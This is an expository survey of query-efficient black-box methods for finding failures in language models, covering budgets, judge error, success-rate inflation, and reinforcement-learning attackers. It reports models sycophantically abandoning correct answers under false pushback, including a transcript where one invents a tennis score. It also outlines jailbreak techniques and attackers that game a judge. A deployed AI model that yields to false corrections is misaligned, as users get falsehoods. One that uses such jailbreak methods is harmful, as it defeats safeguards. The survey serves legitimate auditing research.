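# Sample efficiency of search methods for finding failures in black-box AI models

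## The search problem: rare failures, a judge and a limited number of queries

In black-box auditing, an auditor tests an AI model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), gradients or internal states. Outside researchers often have no other choice, because companies offer many leading models only as a paid service. The model being tested is the *target model*, and a *query* is one input that the auditor sends and the target model answers. Queries take time and money. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *ProEval* that a thorough evaluation of several models can cost thousands of dollars and take days of computing. An audit therefore has a *query budget*, the number of queries it may use, and the *sample efficiency* of a search method is how much it finds per query.

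The *judge* is a program, a classifier or a second language model that labels each of the target model's outputs as a failure or not, sometimes wrongly. The auditor wants to find many different inputs that the judge marks as failures before running out of queries.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, write this down as an optimization problem. A search policy chooses each test case in the light of all earlier test cases and verdicts, and it must stop after a fixed number of them. Its aim is to maximize the value of the failures it has collected, for which they suggest the formula

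U = Σₖ min(nₖ, m),

where nₖ is the number of failures of kind k and m is a cap on the credit that any one kind can earn. Take m = 3. A search that returns forty near-copies of one failure, plus a single example of each of two others, scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A search that returns twelve failures spread evenly over four kinds scores 12, although its raw count is far lower. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, get a similar effect with constraints: the set of inputs must stay under a maximum size, be diverse enough, and trigger failures in a minimum share of the categories under test.

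A search cannot try every input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different messages of twenty tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

### A correct answer abandoned

The running example is an ordinary failure in which a model answers a question correctly, the user wrongly objects, and the model gives up its answer. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,388 conversations, tests for this failure in a task called self-affirmation. It also includes a task called self-correction, in which the first answer is wrong and the user is right to object.

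*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The target model, Qwen3-8B, correctly names Novak Djokovic as the men's singles champion at the 2021 Australian Open. The user says that three sources disagree, and the model stands by its answer. Then the user claims that the official tennis website names Alexander Zverev as the champion. The model apologizes, says it made a mistake, and gives a score for a final that never took place. If each turn counts as one query, the two objections use two queries. The judge here can be a very simple program that checks the reply for a set phrase admitting a mistake.

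Such a program works only if the first answer was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore limits "unsupported yielding" to cases where the model starts with the correct answer and the user's pushback brings no new information. A model that drops a wrong answer when shown evidence has done what it should. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed scripted pushback against eleven frontier models and, for six of them, included arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to rework the problem, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when faced with a fairly confident contrary opinion. A judge that only counted changed answers would not distinguish between these two behaviors.

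How often the failure occurs depends heavily on what the user says. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while false counter-claims turned 13–27.5% of initially correct judgments into incorrect ones. No single wording works on every model. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, the models that moved a lot when the user stated the opposite opinion were generally not the ones that moved when the user merely disputed the answer. An auditor therefore has to use some queries to find out which kind of objection works on a new target model.

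### What blind sampling costs

The simplest method is to draw inputs at random from some fixed source and learn nothing along the way. One could ask a language model for objections over and over, without ever telling it how the earlier ones fared. Suppose a share p of the inputs from that source produces a failure. Then the first find takes 1/p queries on average, and B queries yield Bp finds on average. Each query misses with probability 1 − p, so all B miss with probability (1 − p)ᴮ, and the chance of at least one find is

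1 − (1 − p)ᴮ.

When one input in a thousand fails (p = 0.001), finding the first failure takes 1,000 queries on average. An auditor who makes exactly 1,000 queries has only a 63% chance of seeing a failure, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

| Share of inputs that fail (p) | Average queries to first find | Queries for a 50% chance of a find | Queries for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|
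| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

When p is small, the last column is roughly 3/p. So if 3,000 random queries turn up no failures, that is decent evidence that fewer than one input in a thousand fails, but little evidence that the rate is much lower than that.

Finding several kinds of failure takes more queries than finding a first failure. Suppose the failing thousandth of inputs consists of two kinds, one making up 0.0009 of all inputs and the other 0.0001. Blind sampling takes 10,000 queries on average to find the rarer kind, and by then the auditor has about nine examples of the common one.

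A search method is worth using only if it beats these figures, counting the queries used to train or tune it. If a method needs 5,000 queries before it works well, random sampling would already have found about five failures with the same number of queries at p = 0.001, and about 250 at p = 0.05. At the higher rate, the method would be worth using only if it found a wider variety of failures.

The comparison is complicated because p depends on both the target model and the source of the inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence in its definition of risk. Random strings of words will almost never persuade a model to abandon a correct answer, but random objections from a competent language model sometimes will. Outperforming random strings is therefore very weak evidence that a search method is effective.

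### Four ways to use past queries

Unlike blind sampling, four families of methods use the judge's earlier verdicts to choose new queries. They differ mainly in where they store the information from those verdicts.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning stores what it learns in its weights. The attacker is a language model that writes an objection, the target model replies, and the judge's verdict serves as the reward. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to make objections like the successful ones more likely. Huang and colleagues (2025) produced the tennis conversation this way.

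Evolutionary search maintains a population of inputs. It makes altered copies of them, tries the copies on the target model and keeps the ones that do better. In the version that Wei and colleagues describe, the alterations include swapping words, changing the syntax and moving the request into a different context. Their version can also keep a variant because it adds something new to the population.

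In discrete Bayesian optimization the store is a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that needs little compute and is fitted to past queries to predict the results of new ones. It gives each untried objection a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty, and the search uses its next query on the objection for which the two together look most promising. The optimization is called "discrete" because sentences don't vary continuously, so the search can't use the usual method of moving gradually towards a better input.

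A language model can propose each new attempt based on earlier attempts and their results, which are kept in its context, the text it reads before it writes. This requires no training. In the partial version used in *ProbeLLM* (Huang et al.), a language model reads earlier test cases and writes either a close variant or a case on a new topic, while a search tree outside the model counts failures and determines which case to build on.

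### Why not a fixed list of tests?

A fixed list needs fewer queries than any of these methods and tests every model on the same cases, but it becomes less informative over time. Models released within about a year of the MT-Bench-101 self-affirmation cases passed nearly all of them, yet Huang and colleagues (2025) could still make the same models fail by using an adaptive search to find wordings that weren't on the list. A perfect score on an old list is therefore poor evidence that a model no longer gives in to mistaken corrections.

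The idea of replacing the list with an optimizer is older than the current black-box methods. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) treats auditing as a search for a prompt x and an output o that maximize a score φ(x, o), where the model must produce o when given x. For example, a φ that gives high scores to French prompts with English outputs can be used to find cases where a model switches languages for no reason. The paper's algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time. It ranks all possible replacements using a fast approximation of the score, computes the exact score for the top few, and keeps the best one. On a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it found hundreds of prompts that led to toxic statements about celebrities.

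The approximation needs gradients and the model's probabilities for each token, so ARCA is not a black-box method. However, some of the prompts it found on GPT-2 also caused similar failures in GPT-3. Jones and colleagues (2023) noted that failing inputs are sparse, the search space is discrete, and long runs of queries are expensive. A black-box auditor faces the same obstacles with less information from each query.

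### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Suppose an attacker makes the target model abandon a correct answer in 40% of its attempts. This is the failure rate only for that attacker's messages, which the search selected because they work. The rate among ordinary users who object in ordinary ways cannot be inferred from it, and might be one conversation in five or one in ten thousand. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes red teaming, which looks for unsafe behaviour "without estimating [its] prevalence", from auditing in the narrower sense of measuring a defined property of a system.

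Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that an optimizer can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss real ones because it searched the wrong kind of input or got stuck on a mediocre solution. Missed failures are serious because deployed models handle billions of queries a day, while test sets hold only hundreds or thousands.

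A good estimate of the failure rate can still leave most of the failing inputs unknown. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 safety prompts to the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each in one run and 150 times each in a separate run. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the share of unsafe responses, which was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second. But they missed about half of the prompts that could fail, since the number with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.

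The blind-sampling formula explains this if p is now the chance that a particular prompt fails on a single try. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing all of five tries, but only a 5% chance of passing all of 150. So an auditor has to search for new inputs and also for failures hidden in inputs that have already passed.

Estimation with few queries is studied separately, under names such as active testing and active auditing. Hartmann and colleagues measure a fairness gap, the difference in how accurately a model ranks examples from two demographic groups. They fit two surrogate models to the answers collected so far, one with the largest gap consistent with those answers and one with the smallest, and query the inputs on which the two disagree most. In a test on toxic online comments, this method needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap,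 compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling, which draws at random within fixed groups. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) sorts test questions by how uncertain a stand-in model's answers are, and uses that to decide where expensive human labels will improve the estimate most.

For very rare events, Eshra and colleagues express the small probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of inputs pass a first threshold of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, the final event has a probability of one in a thousand, but the auditor only has to find one-in-ten events at each step. The search concentrates on severe cases, but the auditor, unlike an ordinary attacker, keeps track of the fraction of inputs that pass each threshold.

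Finding failures and estimating how often they occur call for different queries. *ProEval*, by Huang and colleagues, uses a single surrogate model for both aims but selects inputs differently for each. To estimate average performance, it picks the input whose result would most reduce the uncertainty of the average. To discover failures, it favours inputs with a high predicted chance of failing, along with some that it knows little about. A developer who wants to repair a model needs the failing inputs, while a regulator who sets a ceiling on harm needs the failure rate, and queries chosen well for one purpose can be of little use for the other.

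## Fixing the budget and the score before the search starts

To compare the efficiency of search methods, an auditor weighs what each method found against the resources it used. Both can be measured in more than one way, and the choice can reverse the ranking, so the auditor has to fix both measures before the first query. Most of the evidence comes from research on jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The same comparison applies to searches for cases where a model abandons correct answers.

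### What to count as cost

The budget is usually measured in queries to the target, which requires a rule for counting them. In the study that produced the tennis conversation, Huang and colleagues count unique queries, so sending the same input twice counts as one query. This suits their set-up because the target always writes its most likely next token, so the same input always gets the same reply. If the target's replies vary at random, a repeat brings new information and takes as many resources as any other query, so it should count in full. Queries also differ in how much information they return. In the runs on abandoned answers, the attacker learned from the probability that the target assigned to an admission of error. A strict black-box auditor sees only the reply and so learns less from each query.

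Multi-turn methods need limits on restarts as well as turns, because a method that can restart a five-turn conversation twenty times can send the target many more messages than one that cannot restart. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five multi-turn jailbreaking methods under the same limits on turns, retries, interactions with the target and number of strategies tried. The ranking changed substantially, and some methods lost much of their advantage.

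Querying the target may not be the main expense. In *AutoRISE* (2026), which describes an agent that revises its own attack strategies, two search runs cost $115.85 in total. Judging accounted for 54–72% of that because three judges scored every output. A search run in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost roughly $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for renting GPUs to host the attacker, the judge and the open target models. A count of target queries would not show either cost. The attacker's own text also adds to the expense. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which plots success rates against tokens per query, two methods with high success rates used far more tokens than three others with competitive rates.

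The work done by the target, attacker and judge can all be measured in arithmetic operations. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the operations for all three, estimating that a model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens. It compares a template method, which picks at random from eight fixed ways of disguising a request, with iterative refinement, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. With ten queries per request, refinement succeeded on 98% of requests to the model Qwen3-4B and templates on 86%. But templates reached a 50% success rate after an average of 21.2 trillion operations per request, while refinement needed 31.3 trillion. The ranking reverses partly because the second comparison counts operations instead of queries, and partly because it stops at a lower success rate.

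Counting the judge's compute could change the comparison again, because it would favor whichever method needs fewer queries. The judge had 8 billion parameters and read about 2,000 tokens at a time, so by the paper's formula one call takes about 32 trillion operations. That is more than either published total, so the totals seem to leave the judge out.

The right unit for the budget depends on who runs the search, since an outside auditor may pay by the token while a developer may have spare GPUs but limited time. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such experiments, records queries, elapsed time and computation separately, and splits each between improving inputs and sampling outputs. Readers can then weight these measures to suit their own constraints.

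### Sharing the cost of a dataset

Many searches can reuse one dataset of queries and replies, which lowers the number of queries per search. Huang and colleagues trained an "offline" attacker for each target model on 140,000 conversations containing that model's replies, and used the same attacker for every behavior they tested. Their "online" attackers, trained by reinforcement learning as in the tennis example, needed only a few thousand queries, but each new behavior required a new search.

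Suppose that an online search takes 3,000 queries per behavior, and that the offline attacker needs no further queries after its 140,000. For k behaviors the costs are 3,000k and 140,000. They are equal at

k = 140,000 / 3,000 ≈ 47,

so an auditor with more than about 47 behaviors to test would save queries with the offline method, provided that both methods find equally much. If the offline attacker also needed 500 fresh queries per behavior, the break-even point would rise to 140,000 / 2,500 = 56. These figures are illustrative, and the proviso fails in practice. On abandoned answers the offline attacker succeeded in about 10% of test cases, averaged over five targets, and the online attackers in 45%. If cost per success is what matters, the break-even point is 4.5 times higher, at about 210 behaviors. In a second task, which tested whether the target forgot a user's stated preferences,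 the offline attacker never succeeded, and no number of behaviors would make it worthwhile.

The dataset also has to be rebuilt for each new target. But in *AutoRISE*, the search happens once, and testing its results on a further model costs $1 to $3. A developer testing one model for two hundred behaviors and a regulator testing twenty models for one behavior could reasonably divide the same total cost quite differently.

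### When two success rates are comparable

The usual score is a success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such a rate is only an estimate of an underlying quantity. They consider two rates comparable if the underlying quantities are comparable ("conceptual coherence") and the rates measure them accurately ("measurement validity"). They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, which would be an unfair comparison however large the trial.

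In jailbreaking papers, "attack success rate" usually means the share of *goals* achieved, although the name suggests a share of attacks. In the running example, a goal is to make the target give up one particular correct answer. Papers differ in what counts as achieving a goal.

| Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One try | How often does a single attempt at a goal succeed? |
| Any of K tries | For what share of goals does at least one of K attempts succeed? |
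| Best wording, new goals | How well does the strongest wording work on goals that played no part in choosing it? |
| Best wording, same goals | How well did the strongest wording do on the goals used to choose it? |

The measured success rate of the best wording includes some luck. If an auditor tries twenty wordings on the same fifty questions, and each wording really works 10% of the time, the best of them will appear to work about 18.5% of the time on average.

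The goals can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, of which 31% succeeded against Llama 2 7B without any attack. Some requests, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps, don't violate any reasonable reading of the usage policies they were meant to test. Among the ten requests about political activities, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. A test of false corrections would have the same defect if some of its stored "correct" answers were out of date.

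### The best of fifty tries

The commonest trap is to compare a method that gets one try per goal with a method that gets many. Take the 73 questions in the MT-Bench-101 self-affirmation task, and suppose that any objection has a 2% chance of making the target give up its answer. With one try per question the success rate is 2%. With fifty tries per question, and credit whenever at least one of them works, the blind-sampling formula gives

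1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The objections are no better than before. The search has simply used 3,650 queries where the other used 73.

This inflation depends on how the chances of failure are spread over the questions. Suppose instead that 4% of the questions fail half the time and the rest never fail. The one-try rate is still 2%, but the best-of-fifty rate is only 4%. Two methods with the same one-try rate can therefore have best-of-fifty rates that differ by a factor of sixteen.

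Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison gave two methods unequal numbers of tries. A method that varied the target's sampling settings scored 0.89, and GCG, which uses gradients to optimize a string of text added to the request, scored 0.31. The first method drew 392 replies for each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG got one reply, after 500 optimization steps. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%.

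They then drew 49 replies per request under each setting separately. The one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where temperature controls how randomly the target chooses words. The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of seventeen jailbreaking methods on the same model, with about fifty tries, the best method scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, any method scored on its best of K tries should have to beat sending the unmodified request K times.

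A milder version of the problem appears in the 45% average that Huang and colleagues report for online search on abandoned answers. That figure matches the average from taking the better of two variants for each target model. The variant that wrote one message averages 42%, and the one that wrote two averages 39%. An auditor who wanted the 45% would have to run both variants and count both toward the budget.

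Counting the best of fifty attempts is reasonable if real users can also try fifty times. All fifty queries should count toward the method's budget, and the methods it is compared with should get fifty too. A discovery curve shows what each method had found after each number of queries, so readers can compare methods at equal budgets. Researchers in molecular design often summarize such a curve by the area under it.

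### Judge errors when failures are rare

So far we have assumed a perfect judge. If 0.5% of a target's outputs are true failures, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then 10,000 outputs contain 50 failures. The judge flags 45 of them, along with about 100 of the 9,950 harmless outputs. Only 31% of the roughly 145 flagged outputs are true failures, even though the judge classifies about 99% of all outputs correctly.

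In general, if α is the true failure rate, t the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, then

expected measured rate = tα + f(1 − α),

and the share of hits that are real, known as the judge's precision, is tα divided by that sum. The same judge looks excellent or useless depending on how common failures are.

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of hits that are real |
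|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 31% |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 4% |

A judge's published precision is a poor guide to its precision in an audit where failures are much rarer than in the validation set. Judges also disagree widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 outputs. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful outputs, while three general language models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%, so the same outputs would yield very different success rates.

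Scoring each goal by the best of many attempts makes false alarms more likely. If a judge flags 1% of acceptable responses as failures, and its errors are independent, a target that never fails still has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% chance per goal of being flagged at least once in fifty attempts.

A comparison can be unfair even when it uses the same judge throughout, because the judge's errors can differ between targets and between search methods. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that each have a true failure rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge mostly misses failures on one target and mostly raises false alarms on the other, the measured failure rates can be 46% and 60%. They also cite a published case in which two judges ranked two models in opposite order. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet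 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%.

### Searching against the judge

An adaptive search makes these errors worse because it uses its hits to choose the next queries. In the example with a 0.5% failure rate, more than two thirds of the early hits are false. If the false hits have a feature in common that is easy to reproduce, the search will concentrate on that feature, and the proportion of hits that are real failures can fall as the hit count rises.

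Something similar happened in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker that wrote a single message settled on telling the model that its answer was wrong and ordering it to acknowledge the mistake. This efficiently produces an admission of error, which is what the reward measured, but a model can apologize on command and keep its answer. In one transcript about the speed of binary search, the model admits a mistake, repeats its original answer for the average case and adds a false claim about the worst case. A judge that looks for a set phrase does not measure how much of its original answer the model abandoned.

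Language models used as judges can accept answers that have no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted responses made up only of punctuation in up to 35% of cases.

The most direct evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), which collected human labels for more than 6,000 outputs from five attacks on four open models. One attack, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks by the judge's count, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. The labelers also did not rate outputs from late in an attack's optimization as more harmful than early ones. The paper's headline finding, that judges do little better than a coin flip, needs some care because the labelers saw only outputs that another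 automated judge had already flagged. Those are the outputs that matter for a search, but they leave out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right.

One precaution is to score the results with a different judge from the one that guided the search, as Huang and colleagues did on two of their three tasks. This helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that when every other judge got an output wrong, the remaining judge usually did too, so human reviewers need to check a sample of hits from each method. Schwinn and colleagues also advise collecting several hits per goal before declaring success. At a precision of 31%, a single hit is probably false, but eight hits include at least one real failure with 95% probability if their errors are independent, which they would not be for eight near-copies of one message.

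### Repeating the same input

When the target's replies vary at random, a single try is weak evidence about an input. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had an attacker write n = 384 different messages and ran each one m = 50 times, which gave each message its own success rate. Most of the rates were near zero, but a smaller group was well above it.

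Two attackers can have the same average success rate but differ in how their successes are spread across messages. Suppose a tenth of one attacker's messages work every time and the rest never work, while each of another attacker's messages works a tenth of the time. Both have a one-try success rate of 10%. After fifty runs of each message, the first attacker has still succeeded with only a tenth of its messages, and the second with nearly all of them. A developer would find the model failures found by the first attacker much easier to reproduce and fix.

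Repeats compete with new inputs for the same budget. Freenor and colleagues used 384 × 50 = 19,200 trials, which could have paid for 19,200 different messages. If θ is a message's own success rate, the variance of the estimated average is

Var(θ)/n + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(nm).

For a fixed total of nm runs, the standard error is smallest at m = 1, when each message is run once. For the first of the two imaginary attackers, running 384 messages fifty times each gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, while running 19,200 messages once each gives 0.2. Repeats are therefore a poor way to estimate an attacker's average. They are worth running when the auditor wants to know which inputs fail reliably, or suspects hidden failures like those that Broadwater and Broadwater found.

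A search can also choose between improving an input and drawing more replies to the one it has. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the budget as

Σₜ (cost of improvement step t + cost of replies drawn at step t) ≤ B.

Most existing attacks use almost all their computation on the first term. Moving computation to the second raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, and changed which target models looked safest. Some of that gain may be judge error, because each goal's score came from the reply that an automated judge rated most harmful, and drawing more replies gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

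### Measuring variety

Huang and colleagues' single-message attacker had a 51.6% success rate against Qwen3-8B using one pattern for all of its messages. To reward variety, the auditor needs a second score, computed only on inputs that caused failures, because random strings are also varied.

The traditional choice is Self-BLEU. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each text t in a set V, uses all the others as references, and averages:

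Self-BLEU(V) = average over t in V of BLEU(t, V without t).

A lower value means more variety. The value tends to rise with the size of the set because each text has more others to overlap with. This penalizes the method that finds more failures. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) corrects for the size effect by drawing 100 random subsets of equal size from each method's failures and averaging their scores.

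The more basic problem is that Self-BLEU measures wording. Perez, Huang and colleagues used it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They noted that it may be limited and added other statistics, but those also counted word sequences. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses a version based on single words as its main diversity score.

A related measure, the bigram distance, can be a poor guide to how much two texts differ in substance. It is one minus the fraction of all two-word sequences in the two texts that appear in both. "The official site names Zverev" and "the official site names Djokovic" share three of five pairs, so their distance is 0.4, although one is a false correction and the other is true. "The official site names Zverev" and "Zverev won according to tennis authorities" use the same tactic but share no pairs, so their distance is 1, the maximum. *Are We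 Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examines the same mismatch between wording and approach in solutions to mathematics problems.

Embedding distance handles paraphrases better. A model turns each text into a vector, and the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. But the vectors also reflect the topic, so one fixed objection applied to questions about tennis, geography and the Academy Awards can look varied because it repeats each question's content. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that varied embeddings need not mean varied attack styles or types of risk.

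Counting distinct failures comes closest to what an auditor wants, and the capped score from *ProbeLLM* depends on such a count. The count requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. One rule might merge every case in which the user cites a false source, while another would count each source separately and produce many times more failures from the same run. The auditor therefore has to fix the rule in advance and apply it to all methods. False hits also distort this count more than they distort a success rate. If the 45 real hits in the earlier example belong to three kinds, and the 100 false ones are unrelated and stay unmerged, the count will be 103 when only three distinct failures are real.

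## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning starts as an ordinary language model with instructions such as "convince the assistant that its answer is wrong". Several recent attackers learn by *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics problems.

### The training loop

In one round of GRPO, the attacker reads a question and the target's correct answer, and writes a group of K different objections. The target replies to each objection, and the judge gives each reply a score r. The algorithm then compares every objection with the rest of its group by computing its *advantage*, for which *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, gives the formula

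Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the K scores. An objection that scores above the group's mean has a positive advantage, and the update makes its words more likely in future. A negative advantage makes them less likely. The algorithm also limits the credit for changing the probability of any token in one update, so that a single lucky group cannot change the attacker too much. Then the next round begins with another question.

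Suppose the judge scores replies 0 or 1 and one objection in a group of eight works. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful objection gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four of the eight had worked, each successful objection would get +1 and each of the others −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the extra weight this gives to groups with nearly uniform scores as a bias of the method. This bias partly helps an auditor, because it strengthens the learning signal from rare successes. But it also amplifies the judge's mistakes, since a lone false alarm gets the same +2.65 as a lone real failure.

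### When every attempt fails

If all K objections fail, their scores are equal and every advantage is zero, so the auditor has used K queries and the attacker has learned nothing about what works. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes the same problem in training models on hard reasoning problems, where most attempts score 0. In the all-fail case, the standard deviation of the scores is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

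By the blind-sampling formula, a group contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Chance that one objection works (p) | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 32 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% |

At p = 0.001 and K = 8, about 992 of every 1,000 groups contain no success and are wasted. Larger groups don't help much, because a group of 32 is about four times as likely to contain a success but uses four times as many queries. With either size, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries on average to reach its first informative group. Blind sampling needs the same number to find its first success, without the added cost of GPUs for training.

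The attacker can learn sooner if the score distinguishes between failed attempts. A judge might grade replies from 0 to 100, or compare two failed attempts and reward the one that came closer. In their work on abandoned answers, Huang and colleagues used the target's probability of admitting a mistake as the reward, which also distinguishes between failed attempts. An objection that raises this probability from one in a million to one in a thousand earns a higher reward, even though the target still stands by its answer. However, a strict black-box auditor cannot see this probability.

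### Propensity bounds

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed a more general remedy in 2025, called the *propensity bound*. It is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language, according to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The lab used it to train attackers that write realistic prompts for open-weight models. The method draws replies from a separate proposal model, which makes the reward smoother, as explained in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI.

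A bound of this kind comes from importance sampling, in which one draws from a convenient distribution and corrects for the difference. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target answers message x with reply y, q(y | x) the same probability for the proposal model, and S(x, y) the judge's score. Then

log E_p[S(x, y)] ≥ E_q[log S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

The left side is the logarithm of the target's expected score, which is very hard to measure by sampling from the target when failures are rare. The right side uses replies from the proposal model, which readily exhibits the behavior, and subtracts a penalty when the target is less likely than the proposal model to write them.

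Suppose the proposal model always writes the same admission of error, which the target would write once in 5,000 tries after one objection and once in 500 after another. A group of eight tries would probably show no success for either objection. But their bounds differ by log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the attacker can learn to prefer the second. The bound falls far below the true value, and is therefore less useful, when the proposal model writes admissions in words that the target would almost never use.

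The correction requires the probability that the target assigns to a reply written by another model. A developer or anyone running an open-weight model can compute this, but a strict black-box auditor cannot.

### Starting from an easier target

A second remedy is to let the attacker practice on a version of the target that fails more often. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, first trained an add-on to the target's weights that stops it from refusing harmful requests. If W₀ is the original set of weights and ΔW is the change made by the add-on, the attacker faces a target with weights

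W = W₀ + αΔW.

Training begins at α = 1, where the target rarely refuses. When a group's mean score reaches 60 out of 100, α falls by 0.2, and the final stage uses the original target at α = 0.

The experiments used an attacker with 9 billion parameters and two open models as targets, one of them tested both with and without reasoning. For each of these three set-ups, the researchers chose four prohibited requests on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in thousands of attempts, although attempts on the weakened target had often succeeded. Sparse rewards matter most in this situation. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all twelve cases, ranging from under 1% to 61%. Training directly on the original target succeeded at all in only one case, and the propensity bound did little better.

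The ranking changed when one attacker trained on eight requests together. On 39 new requests to the model Gemma 4 31B, the propensity bound reached an average success rate of 60%, the curriculum 44% and direct training 7%. On gpt-oss-120b, all three were between 54% and 63%. Direct training may have done so well there because the attacker learned something from easy requests that it could use on hard ones, an explanation Transluce had proposed earlier. The bound did poorly on single requests at least partly because the attacker often refused to write the attacks, but removing those refusals in one test case gave only one successful run out of three.

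The size of the steps matters. When α fell from 1 to 0 in two steps instead of five, all three runs got as far as the original target and then failed. Ten steps worked no better than five. Each run on a single request cost about $50, and each run on several requests about $200.

Building the easier versions requires access to the target's weights. But a black-box auditor might reproduce the effect seen on gpt-oss-120b by mixing easy and hard cases. In the running example, that would mean training the attacker on both obscure facts, where the target readily abandons its answer, and facts where it does so less readily. None of the work described here has tested this on abandoned answers.

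### Rewarding novelty

Curiosity rewards give the attacker a bonus for writing unfamiliar inputs. They depend only on what the attacker writes, so they require no access to the target, and attempts in a group can score differently even if all of them fail. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong et al., 2024) applied the idea to red teaming because earlier trained attackers produced only a few effective test cases.

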